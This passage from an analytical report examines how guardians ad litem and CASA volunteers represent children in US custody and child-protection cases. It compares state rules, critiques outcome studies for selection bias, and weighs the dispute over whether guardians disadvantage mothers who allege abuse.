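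A six-year-old whose father has beaten him may say that he wants to go home. Brooks warns that such a child may fear life elsewhere or be unable to imagine it, and that children often give the answer an adult seems to want. A lawyer who simply argued for his return could put him in danger, while a guardian who dismissed the request could miss the reason for it. Brooks suggests asking a child of this age who wakes him, who he eats with and who he goes to when he is hurt. If the answer is his grandmother, living with her might give him much of what he misses without sending him back to his father. The best-interests standard gives a better result for this boy too, as long as the guardian treats his wish as evidence and tells the judge about it.

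The case for a lawyer arguing for what the child wants is much stronger when the child is someone like A.G. She could explain why she wanted to move, was doing well at school and would be an adult in about two years. Abramson thought guardians ad litem particularly appropriate for older children with "decided and considered preferences", but under her ruling these children get a lawyer who may argue against those preferences. A sixteen-year-old like A.G. would be better served by a lawyer who argues for what she wants, with an investigator to tell the judge about any risks.

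Age is only a rough guide to this. The girl in *Gabriesheski* was also sixteen, and prosecutors believed her mother had pressured her into changing her story. A lawyer for a teenager still has to find out, in private, whether the instructions are the teenager's own.

### What Wisconsin, Maine and other states do

Wisconsin's Children's Code bars a lawyer who argues for a party from also serving as a guardian ad litem in the same proceeding. The best-known case about this separation, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *E.H. v. Milwaukee County* (1989), also called *In Interest of TL*, concerned a mother. The county said that her six-year-old son needed protection, and she wanted to fight the case and get him back. Her lawyer doubted that she was competent and asked for a guardian ad litem for her. Because tests suggested that she could not manage her son's care, the guardian decided that having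 him home was not in her own best interests and gave up her challenge.

The trial judge found the mother incompetent based on a psychologist's report, without a full hearing. He ruled that her lawyer had to defer to the guardian, and that through the guardian she had "knowingly and voluntarily" given up the right to contest the case, even though she had said the opposite. The appeals court reversed the order. It held that the mother's lawyer had to be free to argue for what she wanted, whatever the guardian thought, and that she was entitled to a full hearing on her competence.

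Wisconsin children have less protection than this suggests. A child of 12 or over gets a lawyer in cases of alleged abuse and in some neglect cases, while a younger child may get a guardian ad litem instead. A guardian whose view is substantially inconsistent with the child's wishes must tell the judge, who then decides whether to appoint a lawyer for the child. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, an appeals court held in 2016 that the rules requiring a lawyer for the child do not cover proceedings to end parental rights. A child may therefore depend on the judge's discretion for a lawyer in the proceedings with the most permanent consequences. Wisconsin law does let the represented person ask the judge to end a guardian's appointment.

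Maine keeps a single guardian and openly treats that person as an investigator. Under the Maine Legislature's *Appointment of guardian ad litem in contested proceedings*, the guardian in a custody case is the court's agent. As in the state's child protection cases, parents can cross-examine the guardian, who must report the child's wishes regardless of what the guardian recommends. This solves Morgan's problem without a second appointment, but the child has no lawyer of their own. In child protection cases, the Maine Legislature's *Parties' rights to representation; legal counsel* lets the guardian or the child ask the judge to appoint one.

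Maine and Kentucky both require a guardian ad litem to tell the court what the child wants, but Kentucky makes an exception if the child objects. Maine's rule prevents a guardian from hiding a disagreement with the child and then claiming that the child wanted it kept quiet. But Kentucky's exception protects a child who is afraid of what a parent will do on hearing that she wants to leave. The exception seems worth having for such a child, though a judge should be able to ask her privately whether the objection is genuine.

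Other states change the advocate's role as the child matures. Katner and colleagues describe Michigan's system, in which every child in an abuse or neglect case gets a lawyer who argues for the child's best interests. If a mature child disagrees with that lawyer, the judge may appoint another who follows the child's instructions. In Maryland, the lawyer follows the child's wishes if the child has "considered judgment" and otherwise argues for best interests. Judging each child's maturity suits individual children better than an age limit, which will misclassify some of them. But it is easier to abuse, because nobody can adjust an age limit to suit their view of the case, whereas a lawyer who dislikes a teenager's choice may treat the choice itself as proof of poor judgment.

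### Showing how the advocate reached a conclusion

A claim about what is good for a child is an inference, even when a guardian states it as plainly as the child's school grades. Other people need to be able to recognize it as an inference and challenge it. Under *Morgan*, parents can question a friend of the court directly. A guardian ad litem does not testify, but has to build the argument from evidence that the other side can test. Even so, nobody may notice evidence that the guardian chose to leave out.

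North Carolina gives parents less opportunity to question the guardian. According to the UNC School of Government's *A/N/D and TPR Cases*, guardians in abuse and neglect cases must convey a child's wishes accurately and objectively. But parents have no absolute right to cross-examine the guardian at the hearing where the judge decides what should happen to the child. The state's courts reason that this hearing is not adversarial, and the judge may consider hearsay if it is relevant, reliable and necessary. The guardian's lawyer must attend, but the volunteer who visited the child need not, unless someone obtains a subpoena or court order. A judge can therefore read the volunteer's opinion that a foster home is best for a child without hearing from the volunteer.

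A lawyer can also begin preparing a challenge before the guardian ad litem writes a report. In *Jennifer M. v. Franz Maurer, 2010 WI App 8* (2009; Wisconsin State Public Defender's copy), a state appeals court held that an adult under guardianship may have her lawyer present when a guardian ad litem interviews her for a report to the court. The lawyer can then object if the guardian ad litem later reports a hesitant answer as a firm one.

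A guardian can show the reasoning behind a recommendation by reporting the child's words, the guardian's own observations and the conclusions separately, and by naming the standard used. To do this, A.G.'s guardian would have had to write that she wanted to live near her sister, that he knew about the Florida home only from what she and her father told him, and that he expected her to do well there because of her record in Kentucky. He would also have had to say whether he was recommending the move because she wanted it or because he thought it was best for her.

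## Volunteer child advocates in Texas: did children with an advocate do better?

A guardian ad litem can explain a recommendation clearly and still give bad advice. To learn whether advocates help, researchers compare children who had one with children who did not. CASA volunteers are the easiest advocates to study this way, because many American courts don't have enough of them for every child.

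CASA programmes operate in 49 states and serve more than 200,000 children a year, according to Crane, Bailey and colleagues' *Ohio CASA Evaluation* (2023). A volunteer interviews relatives and teachers, reads the court file, looks for services such as counselling, and recommends to the judge where the child should live. The volunteer then checks whether everyone is following the judge's orders. Caliber Associates' *Evaluation of CASA Representation* (2004), a national study carried out with the association that oversees CASA programmes, found that judges accepted all or almost all of a volunteer's recommendations in more than four out of five cases. Some of that agreement may come from volunteers recommending what the child welfare agency already wanted.

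### Which children get a volunteer

Cynthia Osborne, then at the University of Texas at Austin, led two studies of Texas foster children. One of them, *Who gets a CASA?* (Osborne, Warner-Doe and Lawson, 2019), examined which children were appointed a volunteer. It covered 32,349 children in the parts of the state with CASA programmes. About 56 percent had a volunteer, and these children tended to have more complex and severe cases than the others.

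Osborne, Lawson and Manrique-Betanzos (2018) presented an earlier version under the same title, which covered 31,371 children and gives the size of the differences. With other factors held constant, the odds of getting a volunteer were about twice as high for children in large sibling groups, 52 percent higher for teenagers, and 37 percent higher for children who had suffered three or more types of maltreatment. Having caregivers with several risk factors, or several earlier child welfare cases, raised the odds by a little over 20 percent.

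It is harder to find a permanent home for four siblings or a fifteen-year-old than for one baby. So if children with volunteers end up in permanent homes less often, that may be because judges assigned volunteers to children who were already harder to place, a problem researchers call selection bias.

### How weighting corrects for harder cases

Osborne's second study, of what happened to the children, used inverse probability weighting to try to remove this bias. Researchers estimate each child's chance of getting a volunteer from recorded facts, such as age and past maltreatment. They then give more weight to children who got a volunteer despite a low chance, or did not get one despite a high chance. A child who got a volunteer despite a 20 percent chance counts as five children (1 divided by 0.2), because she also represents four similar children who did not get one.

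Suppose a county has 100 hard cases and 100 easier ones, and judges give volunteers to 80 of the hard cases and 20 of the easier ones. Suppose also that volunteers make no difference, so 20 percent of children in hard cases and 60 percent in easier cases go home, with or without a volunteer.

| | With a volunteer | Without a volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 80 children, 16 go home | 20 children, 4 go home |
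| Easier cases | 20 children, 12 go home | 80 children, 48 go home |
| All cases, unweighted | 28 percent go home | 52 percent go home |

The volunteers look harmful even though they had no effect. With weighting, each child in a hard case with a volunteer counts as 1.25 children (1 divided by 0.8), and each child in an easier case with a volunteer counts as 5 (1 divided by 0.2). The children with volunteers now represent 100 hard cases and 100 easier ones. Children go home in 20 of the hard cases and 60 of the easier ones, which is 40 percent overall. The weighted rate for children without volunteers is also 40 percent, so the false gap disappears.

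But weighting can only correct for facts that somebody recorded. Suppose that in half of the hard cases the father behaved alarmingly in court. The judge saw this, but no database records it. The judges give volunteers to all 50 children with alarming fathers and to 30 of the other 50. Only 10 percent of the children with alarming fathers go home, compared with 30 percent of the others. The weights stay the same, because 80 percent of the hard cases still get a volunteer, but the weighted share of children who go home is now about 39 percent with a volunteer and 45 percent without. The volunteers still have no effect, yet they seem to keep six children in every hundred from going home. Studying more children would not remove this error.

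### Slightly fewer children went home

Osborne, Warner-Doe and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes*, applied this method to 31,754 Texas foster children. They used an intent-to-treat design, which counts every child assigned a volunteer, however much work the volunteer did. They checked whether each child went home; if not, whether the child was adopted; and if not, whether a relative became the child's permanent guardian.

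Children with volunteers had lower odds of reaching a permanent home of any kind and lower odds of going back to their parents. Among those who did not go home, children with volunteers had higher odds of adoption. Among the rest, they had lower odds of getting a relative as guardian. Kathleen LaValle, the president of Dallas CASA, quotes the article's percentages in a reply to it:

| How the case ended | With a volunteer | Without a volunteer |
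|---|---|---|
| Child returned to parents | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Adoption | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Relative became guardian | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| No permanent home | 9.3% | 8.2% |

These differences are small. About 17,800 of the children had volunteers. If the volunteers caused all of the differences, roughly 440 fewer of those children went home and 200 more ended up without a permanent home.

The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), a group that campaigns against removing children from their families, made the result sound much worse. NCCPR's *#CASAsoWhite* (2019) describes children with volunteers as 16 percent less likely to go home and 20 percent less likely to find a permanent home. Taken literally, the second figure would mean that only about 73 percent of children with volunteers found a permanent home, but 91 percent did. The figures are almost certainly reductions in odds,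 which are much larger than the matching reductions in probability when an outcome is very common. As odds, they imply gaps of about 3.6 percentage points for going home and 1.9 for a permanent home, which are somewhat larger than the gaps in the table but far smaller than a fifth.

NCCPR also reports that Texas CASA, the statewide association, commissioned and paid for the study. This makes the result more believable, since any pressure from the funder would have been toward a result more favorable to CASA.

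### The reply from Dallas

If LaValle has the facts right, her most damaging objection concerns children still in foster care when the study ended. She writes that the researchers counted them as having no permanent home, even though some had relatives who were preparing to adopt them. Harder cases probably take longer, so this would make the volunteers' results look worse, and it could easily account for the whole 1.1-point gap in permanent homes. It explains less of the gap in children going home. Even if the extra 1.1 percent all went home later, that gap would only shrink from 2.5 points to 1.4.

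She is also right that the study should have separated adoption by relatives from adoption by strangers. A boy whose aunt adopts him may live just as he would if she became his guardian. Among the children Dallas CASA served, adoptions by relatives outnumbered other adoptions by nearly 50 percent. The shift from guardianship to adoption in Texas may therefore be partly a change of legal form, and NCCPR goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that volunteers steer children towards strangers.

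LaValle is partly right to object that the two groups were very different to begin with. The raw differences she lists do not discredit the weighting, which is meant to deal with groups that start out different. But she also quotes the researchers acknowledging that unobserved differences probably remain, and a hidden difference weaker than the one in the example above could produce the whole Texas gap.

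LaValle mainly argues that judges decide where children live, so a study of those decisions shows nothing about volunteers. This is her weakest argument, because volunteers make recommendations to influence judges, and judges mostly accept them. CASA organisations also present these outcomes as part of their work. Texas CASA's *Leadership In Public Policy* lists family reunification, when possible, and less time in foster care among its legislative priorities. In a post for Family Reunification Month, CASA of Travis County advertised that 81 percent of children in its closed cases had gone to their families, adoptive homes or relatives. LaValle is at least consistent, since she declines to take credit for good figures in Dallas. She is also right that the study has no record of what the volunteers recommended, so nobody can tell whether they advised against sending children home or supported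 it and were overruled.

Nearly 35 percent of Dallas CASA's children whose cases closed between January 2018 and October 2019 went home, a higher share than in either statewide group. This does not refute the study, because Dallas judges may send more children home regardless of who represents them, and LaValle gives no figures for Dallas children without volunteers. Her figures also leave out unfinished cases, which she says the statewide figures include.

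Finally, she argues that state databases miss most of what volunteers do, such as being a reliable adult in a child's life at a frightening time. This is true of the Texas data, but Caliber Associates also had interviews with children and caregivers.

### Evidence from outside Texas

Caliber Associates compared 2,831 children from a national survey and adjusted for their age, history and level of risk. Children with and without volunteers did not differ significantly on 15 of 16 measures, including school achievement, depression and exposure to violence. On the remaining measure, adolescents with volunteers reported slightly less support from adults, 4.4 on a five-point scale compared with 4.6. Children with volunteers received more services, about six on average compared with five, but the two groups had the same share of their caseworker-listed needs met.

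Selection bias was probably much worse here than in Texas. Caseworkers rated 40 percent of the children with volunteers as being at severe risk, compared with 14 percent of the others. Among closed cases, 89 percent of the children with volunteers had spent time in care outside the home, compared with 18 percent of those without. Volunteers are unlikely to have caused a difference that large, especially since many of these children were already living away from home within a few months of the first report.

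Caliber Associates also offered, as strong evidence of selection, a statistical test in which how a case ended predicted whether the child had been given a volunteer. The test does not show selection, because the same pattern would appear if the volunteers had caused the endings. NCCPR makes the opposite mistake when it treats the 2004 and 2019 studies as confirming each other, since two studies with the same bias will tend to agree.

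Volunteers spent over an hour less per month on the cases of Black children than on those of other children, and the researchers could not explain the difference. This finding did not depend on comparing children with and without volunteers.

In Ohio's evaluation, one of the few outcome studies since 2020, the results depended heavily on the comparison group. Crane and colleagues first compared 374 children who had volunteer advocates with 82 children in the same two counties who did not. Children with volunteers had nearly four times the odds of going home and ten times the odds of a permanent home. Most of these benefits disappeared when children with volunteers were compared with children in counties that had no CASA programme. In the one large metropolitan county, white children with volunteers had about 70 percent lower odds of going home. Children of colour with volunteers there had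 half the odds of a permanent home, according to the evaluation's table, although its text reports no difference.

The volunteers' very good results within counties probably come from how one county assigns cases. Lucas County supplied 342 of the 374 children with volunteers. Its volunteers choose their cases, and lawyers get those left after three rounds. If volunteers avoid the families who seem hopeless, the children left to the lawyers will do worse, however good the lawyers are. Selection probably makes Lucas County's volunteers look better than they are, the opposite of its likely effect in Texas.

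*Literature Review of Studies on the Effectiveness of Advocacy Models for Children* (2021), by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, covers 37 studies, including the Texas outcome study. In four of them, children with volunteers were less likely to go home, and in two they were more likely to. Results on permanent homes were also inconsistent. The clearest pattern was in adoption, which was more common for children with a volunteer in nine of the ten studies that looked at it.

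Much of the older research compared types of advocate with each other. *National Evaluation of the Impact of Guardians Ad Litem in Child Abuse* (Condelli, 1988) compared private lawyers, staff lawyers, law students, volunteers paired with lawyers, and volunteers who acted as guardians themselves. According to OPPAGA's summary of the results, which came from 245 cases in six states, children with volunteers were more likely to get appropriate services than children with private lawyers or law students. The evaluation recommended using volunteers either as guardians or paired with lawyers. Too few cases had closed to show which advocates' cases closed faster, and the evaluation could not show whether having a volunteer is better than having no advocate.

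A randomised trial would deal with selection, because chance makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded. OPPAGA found only two such trials. One, a 1991 California trial by a researcher named Abramson (not the Kentucky judge), matched minority families with volunteers of similar background. It included 122 children from only 56 families. Among cases still open at the end, 7 percent of children with a volunteer had a plan for long-term foster care, compared with 29 percent of the others, and more of the children with a volunteer had a plan to go home. Among closed cases, however, children with a volunteer were more likely to have gone to adoptive homes and less likely to be with parents or guardians.

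Splitting the results this way loses much of the benefit of randomisation. If volunteers affect which cases close, the closed cases in the two groups are no longer comparable. Still, the extra adoptions match the pattern in the larger studies, which makes it somewhat more likely that volunteers cause some of them.

The other trial, published by Pott in 2016, assigned 409 children in Flint, Michigan, either to a lawyer working with a social worker or to a lawyer alone. The same lawyers handled both groups, so differences in their skill could not explain the results. Children assigned a team were more likely to live with relatives, and their parents faced fewer petitions to end their parental rights. These results are encouraging for teams, but the trial did not test CASA volunteers.

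Volunteers probably changed little about where Texas children ended up, though they may have led to a few more adoptions. Selection bias could easily mask a small harm or benefit.

A better trial would not be hard to design, and Caliber Associates suggested running one where children are already waiting for volunteers. Tuff, in *Court Appointed Special Advocates*, reports 429 children on such a list in Snohomish County, Washington. Assigning volunteers there by lottery would leave the same number of children without one, and would be at least as fair as letting volunteers pick. The National CASA/GAL Association's *Research and Effectiveness* page, which presents studies chosen for "high methodological quality", cites the Texas appointment study but leaves out the outcome study. It gives more space to judges' opinions, 93 percent of them favourable, but Minnesota's judges were also mostly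 satisfied with guardians whose files showed serious gaps.

### What would count as doing better

In the Texas table, children with a volunteer were 2.5 percentage points less likely to return to their parents and 2.7 points more likely to be adopted. Someone who thinks children belong with their parents will see this as harm, while someone who prefers adoption to years of uncertainty will see a benefit. The usual measure, "permanency", counts return, adoption and guardianship as equally good, and on that measure children with a volunteer did worse by 1.1 points. NCCPR ranks going home first, then living with a relative, then adoption by strangers. LaValle thinks adoption by a relative is clearly better than guardianship once the parents have lost their rights. More data can't settle this, because they disagree about what is good for a child, as two guardians applying the best-interests standard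 might.

Speed has the same problem as a measure. A volunteer can shorten a case by agreeing to the first adoptive family available, or lengthen it by persuading the judge to give a mother six more months to finish drug treatment. If the mother recovers, winning that extra time may be the most useful thing anyone did for the child, but it counts as a failure in a study that treats shorter cases as better.

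Safety seems less open to dispute, but it is hard to measure. Caliber Associates counted new reports of abuse and found no significant difference between the groups. But a volunteer who visits every week may notice abuse that others miss, so good volunteers could increase the number of reports. The number of children who return to foster care after going home is also a flawed measure, because a programme can lower it by sending home only the safest cases. A better measure would be the share of all the children, including those who never went home, who are living safely with their family two years later, though this assumes that a safe family home is better than a safe adoptive one.

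Researchers also need to decide in advance whether a rise or a fall in each measure counts as good. In Ohio's metropolitan county, children with volunteers changed placements more often, and Crane and colleagues suggested that the volunteers might be finding better matches. Children with volunteers in that county also had fewer preventable emergency room visits, which the evaluation counted as a benefit. In rural counties they had more, and the evaluation suggested that volunteers might be encouraging families to seek care. Each explanation is possible, but if a rise and a fall both count in the programme's favour, the measure cannot show that the programme failed.

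If the child's expressed wishes are what matters, a study should measure whether the court heard them. OPPAGA describes LeVezu's 2016 study of 872 Washington children, which found that children with only a volunteer or a best-interests lawyer attended 6 percent of hearings, compared with 29 percent for children represented only by a lawyer who followed their instructions. An advocate of best interests might not object to this difference, and might even think that a nine-year-old should not attend a hearing about her parents' drug use.

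Former foster children can also say whether an advocate helped them. The National CASA/GAL Association cites interviews by Katz and Geiger with 15 young people in New York, who described their volunteers as "fierce advocates". All 15 had a volunteer, so the interviews cannot show how they would have managed without one. Crane and colleagues ran focus groups with 21 college students who had been in foster care. Many wished they had had more say in court and over where they lived. Only two had had a CASA volunteer, and eleven knew of no volunteer or lawyer acting as their guardian, or were not sure whether they had one.

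These students were already in college, in a programme that offers former foster children mentoring and peer support. Young people who left care without a home are much harder to find and survey. Even in a complete survey, a woman whose adoptive parents took her in as a baby could say whether she had a happy childhood, but she could not compare it with the one she would have had if the judge had sent her home.

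## Guardians in custody disputes: the evidence on bias

Most children in the studies of CASA volunteers were in foster care. In custody disputes between parents, a guardian ad litem's recommendation usually helps either the mother or the father, so researchers can check whether guardians tend to favor one of them. In a national study of published court opinions, mothers who accused fathers of abuse did worse in cases with a guardian than in cases without one, though the guardians may not have been the reason.

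### Who appoints the guardian and who pays

*Guardians Ad Litem* (1995), an audit by the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, describes when judges in that state appointed guardians in custody disputes. A judge had to appoint one if there was reason to believe that the child was a victim of abuse or neglect, and could appoint one in any other dispute over custody or visits. Judges typically did so only when the dispute was very bitter or when the evidence was likely to support the allegations. Counties paid most of the cost, which averaged about $450 a case in 1993, and recovered some of it from parents, usually in divorces.

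Parents in New Hampshire pay more of the cost themselves. For *Guardians ad Litem in the New Hampshire Court System* (2025), Fitzelle-Jones, Symer and Mirkarimi interviewed 23 people on behalf of the state's supreme court, and they describe a two-tier system. In 2011 the legislature abolished the fund that paid for guardians when divorcing parents were poor. Since then, most poor families have gone without a guardian, although some guardians reduce their fees or work for free. By July 2025 the court was planning to pilot a return to public funding in four courts.

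Private payment creates a conflict of interest. Guardians told the researchers they had trouble collecting fees when they made recommendations that the parent paying most of the bill opposed. A guardian who worries about this has a reason to favour the richer parent, whatever the guardian thinks of mothers and fathers in general.

It is hard to measure how far judges rely on guardians, because a judge who agrees with a guardian might have reached the same conclusion alone. *Allegations of Family Violence in Court* (Harman and Lorandos, 2021) examined 151 appealed cases in which a guardian or a custody evaluator (a neutral expert whom the court appoints to assess the family) had concluded that one parent was turning the child against the other. The court disagreed in about 25 of them, or 16.6 percent. The courts did not necessarily agree in the rest, because some opinions may not have addressed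 the professional's view. The researchers also could not count the cases in which a guardian cleared a parent and the judge overruled the guardian.

### What 4,338 court opinions show

Joan Meier, a law professor at George Washington University, and four colleagues tested complaints that family courts disbelieve parents who report abuse. The university's *Draft Summary Overview of Family Court Outcomes Study* summarizes their results, published in 2019. The team found more than 15,000 potentially relevant court opinions published online from 2005 to 2014. Two coders narrowed these to 4,338, excluding cases brought by the state and those with same-sex parents. For each opinion, coders recorded 45 items, such as whether a parent alleged abuse, whether the court believed the claim, whether a guardian took part and where the child ended up. About 84 percent of the opinions came from appeals.

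The guardian figures come from the 2,794 cases in which only one parent accused the other of abuse. A parent "lost custody" if the child lived mainly with that parent at the start and the court then gave primary custody to the other parent.

| | Without a guardian | With a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Court believed the mother's abuse claim | 38% (565 of 1,486) | 33% (230 of 703) |
| Mother who alleged abuse lost custody | 25% (225 of 916) | 36% (159 of 437) |
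| Father who alleged abuse lost custody | 13% (11 of 85) | 10% (4 of 42) |

The gap was widest when the mother alleged that the father had abused the child both physically and sexually. These mothers lost custody 41 percent of the time without a guardian and 79 percent with one, though there were only 36 of them. When the mother alleged only physical abuse of the child, the figures were 23 and 51 percent. Courts believed fathers' claims at almost the same rate whether or not there was a guardian, 32 and 31 percent. The pattern was similar for custody evaluators, with 42 percent of mothers losing custody when there was an evaluator and 23 percent when there was not.

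George Washington University describes mothers as 1.76 times more likely to lose custody when there is a guardian, but 1.76 is an odds ratio. In terms of probability, they were about 1.5 times as likely, which is still a large difference. The raw counts also give exactly 1.76, so the figure apparently isn't adjusted for how serious the claims were or how good the evidence was.

The evidence that guardians disadvantage mothers in particular is much weaker. The report calculates that a mother's odds of losing custody were 2.2 times a father's without a guardian and 5.4 times a father's with one, and concludes that guardians "greatly intensify gender differences". But the second figure is based on 42 fathers, of whom only four lost custody. If four more had lost, the figure would have been about 2.4. Even if guardians affected mothers and fathers equally, a gap this large between the two ratios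 would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time.

### Why the guardians may not be the cause

Judges do not assign guardians at random, so the selection bias that complicated the Texas results could affect these too, in either direction. Under a law like Minnesota's, a judge may appoint a guardian because there is already reason to believe the child has been abused. Courts should then believe mothers more often in cases with a guardian. Since they believed mothers less often, the raw figures would understate any harm guardians did to mothers' cases. But a judge may also appoint a guardian because he suspects the mother has coached the child, or because the father can afford both a guardian and a better lawyer. Mothers in those cases would have lost more often even without a guardian.

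Accusations of "parental alienation" could have the same effect. The term has no agreed definition but generally means that one parent is undermining the child's relationship with the other. *United States Child Custody Outcomes in Cases Involving Parental Alienation* (Meier, Dickson and colleagues, 2019) found that mothers who alleged abuse were about twice as likely to lose custody if the father accused them of alienation (50 percent, compared with 26 percent without that accusation). If fathers alleged alienation in 10 percent of cases without a guardian and 30 percent of cases with one, mothers with guardians would lose custody about 5 percentage points more often even if guardians had no effect. Other differences between the cases could account for the rest of the 12-point gap in the table.

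Guardians may also bring up alienation themselves, in which case the accusation would be part of how they influence the result. The George Washington University study calls guardians and evaluators "frequent proponents of the alienation label" but gives no count of how often they used it. The coders recorded guardians' opinions, but the main figures compare cases only by whether a guardian took part, grouping guardians who supported the mother with those who opposed her. Separating the two groups would be a more direct test, although a guardian who opposed a mother may have had good reasons.

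Published opinions are an unrepresentative sample of custody disputes. Most parents who settle never produce one, and the researchers found that parents who had lost custody were overrepresented among the appeals. If a guardian's report persuades both parents to agree, their case probably never enters the data. In the guardian cases that remain, at least one parent kept fighting, often because the guardian's advice went against that parent. The researchers found that the effect of the parent's sex was the same in appeals and trial court opinions, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had no settled cases to compare with either.

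The most important gap in the evidence is that nobody knows which accusations were true. The figures would be the same whether guardians helped judges reject false accusations, which protects the child they represent, or dismiss true ones, which may send the child to live with an abuser.

Outside research does not close this gap. The George Washington report cites a review by Kathleen Faller of studies in which 50 to 72 percent of child sexual abuse claims in custody cases were likely valid. Harman and Lorandos cite an analysis by Trocmé and Bala of 7,672 child maltreatment investigations, in which 12 percent of the allegations were fabricated in cases where parents were also disputing custody or visits. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because many claims cannot be proved but were not invented. A parent may be honestly mistaken, or may be right but lack evidence.

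Courts believed 21 percent of mothers' claims that alleged only sexual abuse when there was no guardian, and 17 percent when there was one. If Faller's range holds for the cases in the study, courts were rejecting most valid sexual abuse claims with or without a guardian, and guardians would be a small part of a much larger problem. But the claims that reach a published opinion may be weaker or harder to prove than those in Faller's studies.

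An arrest, prosecution or protection order is some evidence of abuse, but not proof. Courts believed 36 percent of mothers' claims with such a record and 26 percent of those without. A comparison of cases with and without a guardian would be fairer if it included only claims with such a record, because the evidence would be more alike.

### The test by Harman and Lorandos

Jennifer Harman, a psychologist, and Demosthenes Lorandos, a lawyer who specialises in alienation cases, listed 30 flaws in the 2019 study and ran their own. They took 967 reports of appeals in which alienation had been alleged or found, choosing roughly equal numbers of accused mothers and fathers. Nineteen students coded the reports without being told the hypotheses, which the researchers had registered in advance.

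Harman and Lorandos compared outcomes for mothers and fathers in 176 cases where a guardian or evaluator had found alienation. They found no significant difference in who lost custody or time with the child.

Meier, Dickson and colleagues (2022) reply in *The trouble with Harman and Lorandos's attempted refutation* that this does not test their finding. They had compared cases with and without guardians, while Harman and Lorandos looked only at cases that had a guardian or an evaluator. This objection is correct, because even if guardians doubled every accused parent's risk of losing custody, the comparison between mothers and fathers would look the same. The test also begins too late. If guardians are biased against mothers, the bias would probably affect which parent they decide is alienating the child, and the test included only cases where that decision had already been made.

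The rebuttal also covers the wider claim that courts favour fathers. Harman and Lorandos had reported that the odds of losing custody were 1.73 times as high for fathers accused of alienation as for accused mothers. Meier and colleagues found that about 18 percent of the cases were miscoded, more often for fathers, and that the analysis had left out 764 of 953 cases because of a mistake in defining "custody loss". In their corrected version, 14.8 percent of accused fathers and 11.7 percent of accused mothers lost custody, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the guardian test used the same definition of custody loss, it too would have included far fewer cases than the 176 reported.

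Harman and Lorandos found more unfounded abuse allegations against fathers than against mothers. The rebuttal by Meier and her colleagues also overreaches by inferring from this that courts disbelieve mothers more often. The variable counts unfounded allegations and leaves out every case in which a claim against the accused parent succeeded. It also counts each failed claim separately, so a mother who makes four adds four to the total. The total therefore cannot show how often courts disbelieve either sex.

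Harman and Lorandos's criticism of the guardian figures is stronger than their test. They argue that guardians see much more evidence than appears in a published opinion, so a guardian who rejects an abuse claim is not necessarily untrained or biased. They are right, and the George Washington report goes too far when it concludes that guardians "hurt protective mothers' cases". But seeing more evidence does not make a guardian unbiased. A guardian who expects mothers to exaggerate may interview more people and still discount what the mother's witnesses say.

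Both sides have used their results to campaign for changes in the law. The George Washington report urges Congress to amend the Act that requires guardians in abuse cases, so that child welfare agencies can't apply alienation theory when they assess reports of abuse. *Evidence of Parental Alienation for the Domestic Abuse Bill* (Ludmer, 2021), a collection for a campaign group that wants lawmakers to take alienation seriously, reprints Harman and Lorandos's article.

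Later work has not settled the dispute. Meier (2022), in *Denial of Family Violence in Court*, argues that the data from the 2019 study validate the complaints of thousands of parents, most of them mothers. The data support the complaint that courts often disbelieve these mothers, but they don't establish that the courts were wrong. Varavei and Harman, in *The Science Behind Media's Harmful Bias Regarding Parental Alienation*, examine 200 published Canadian decisions to test whether courts dismiss mothers' claims when fathers allege alienation. Every case in their sample has both an abuse claim against the father and an alienation claim by him, so there are no cases without an alienation claim to compare them with, and the sample cannot show how much difference that claim makes.

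Meier and her colleagues accept that neither their study nor Harman and Lorandos's can directly show how often abuse claims are true, or how often parents use alienation claims to defeat true ones. Both studies found that mothers and fathers alike are much more likely to lose custody when a court judges that they are alienating the child. The researchers disagree about whether courts and guardians make that judgment fairly when a mother has reported abuse.

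### Complaints from both sides in Minnesota

Minnesota's 1995 audit followed complaints about guardians, mostly from contested divorces. Some people said that guardians favoured mothers, and others said that they favoured fathers. Complaints from both sides do not show that the guardians were fair, because one parent usually loses a custody fight and may blame the guardian. Such complaints would be likely if every guardian were fair, if half favoured mothers and half fathers, or if nearly all of them leaned the same way.

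The auditors therefore also surveyed judges, family lawyers and public defenders about guardians' bias, training and investigations. The vast majority of judges were satisfied with their guardian programmes overall. Even in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, 84 percent rated them positively, as did all responding judges in neighbouring Ramsey County. Lawyers and public defenders gave much lower ratings. Those who had served as guardians were more favourable than those who had not, which suggests that the answers depended partly on respondents' roles.

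Hennepin's public defenders were especially critical. They reported that guardians did not investigate cases adequately, and many added that volunteers in juvenile court were unwilling to oppose social workers. Such deference is a different bias from favouring mothers or fathers. A guardian who always defers to social workers adds nothing to their recommendation, but a judge may treat the guardian's agreement as a second, independent opinion.

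Some guardians had little preparation for judging claims of abuse. Thirty-three Minnesota counties required no basic training. The auditors recommended that future training cover family violence, and they also wanted guidelines for working with parents who had protection orders. Training might help guardians recognise abuse, but it could also teach them to expect abuse or alienation, depending on who runs the course.

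There is less evidence about race and class. The auditors estimated that fewer than 10 percent of Minnesota's guardians came from minority groups and almost three-quarters were women, but these figures do not measure how guardians treated families. If guardians automatically favoured parents of their own sex, a mostly female workforce should have helped mothers, which is not the pattern in the national figures. The clearest racial difference found so far is in child protection, where CASA volunteers spent less time on Black children's cases, though this may not have changed their recommendations. New Hampshire's experience shows that income affects who gets a guardian, but it is not evidence of whether guardians prefer better-off parents once appointed.

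The national studies and the Minnesota audit also did not measure what individual guardians believed about mothers, fathers or abuse before they took a case. A guardian who thinks many mothers invent abuse and one who thinks almost none do could read the same file and recommend different outcomes. To find out how much such beliefs matter, researchers would have to ask guardians about them first and then compare their recommendations in similar cases.

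### Why one case cannot reveal a biased guardian

When a guardian rejects a mother's claim of abuse, she can rarely tell whether his judgment was biased or reasonable, because she has seen him handle only one case.

Suppose a fair guardian would support 40 percent of mothers' abuse claims, and a guardian biased against mothers would support 30 percent. Over ten cases, the biased guardian would support about three claims. A fair guardian would have a 38 percent chance of supporting three or fewer because of which cases came up, so ten cases provide very little evidence of bias. Over 100 cases, the biased guardian would support about 30 claims, and a fair one would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of supporting 30 or fewer.

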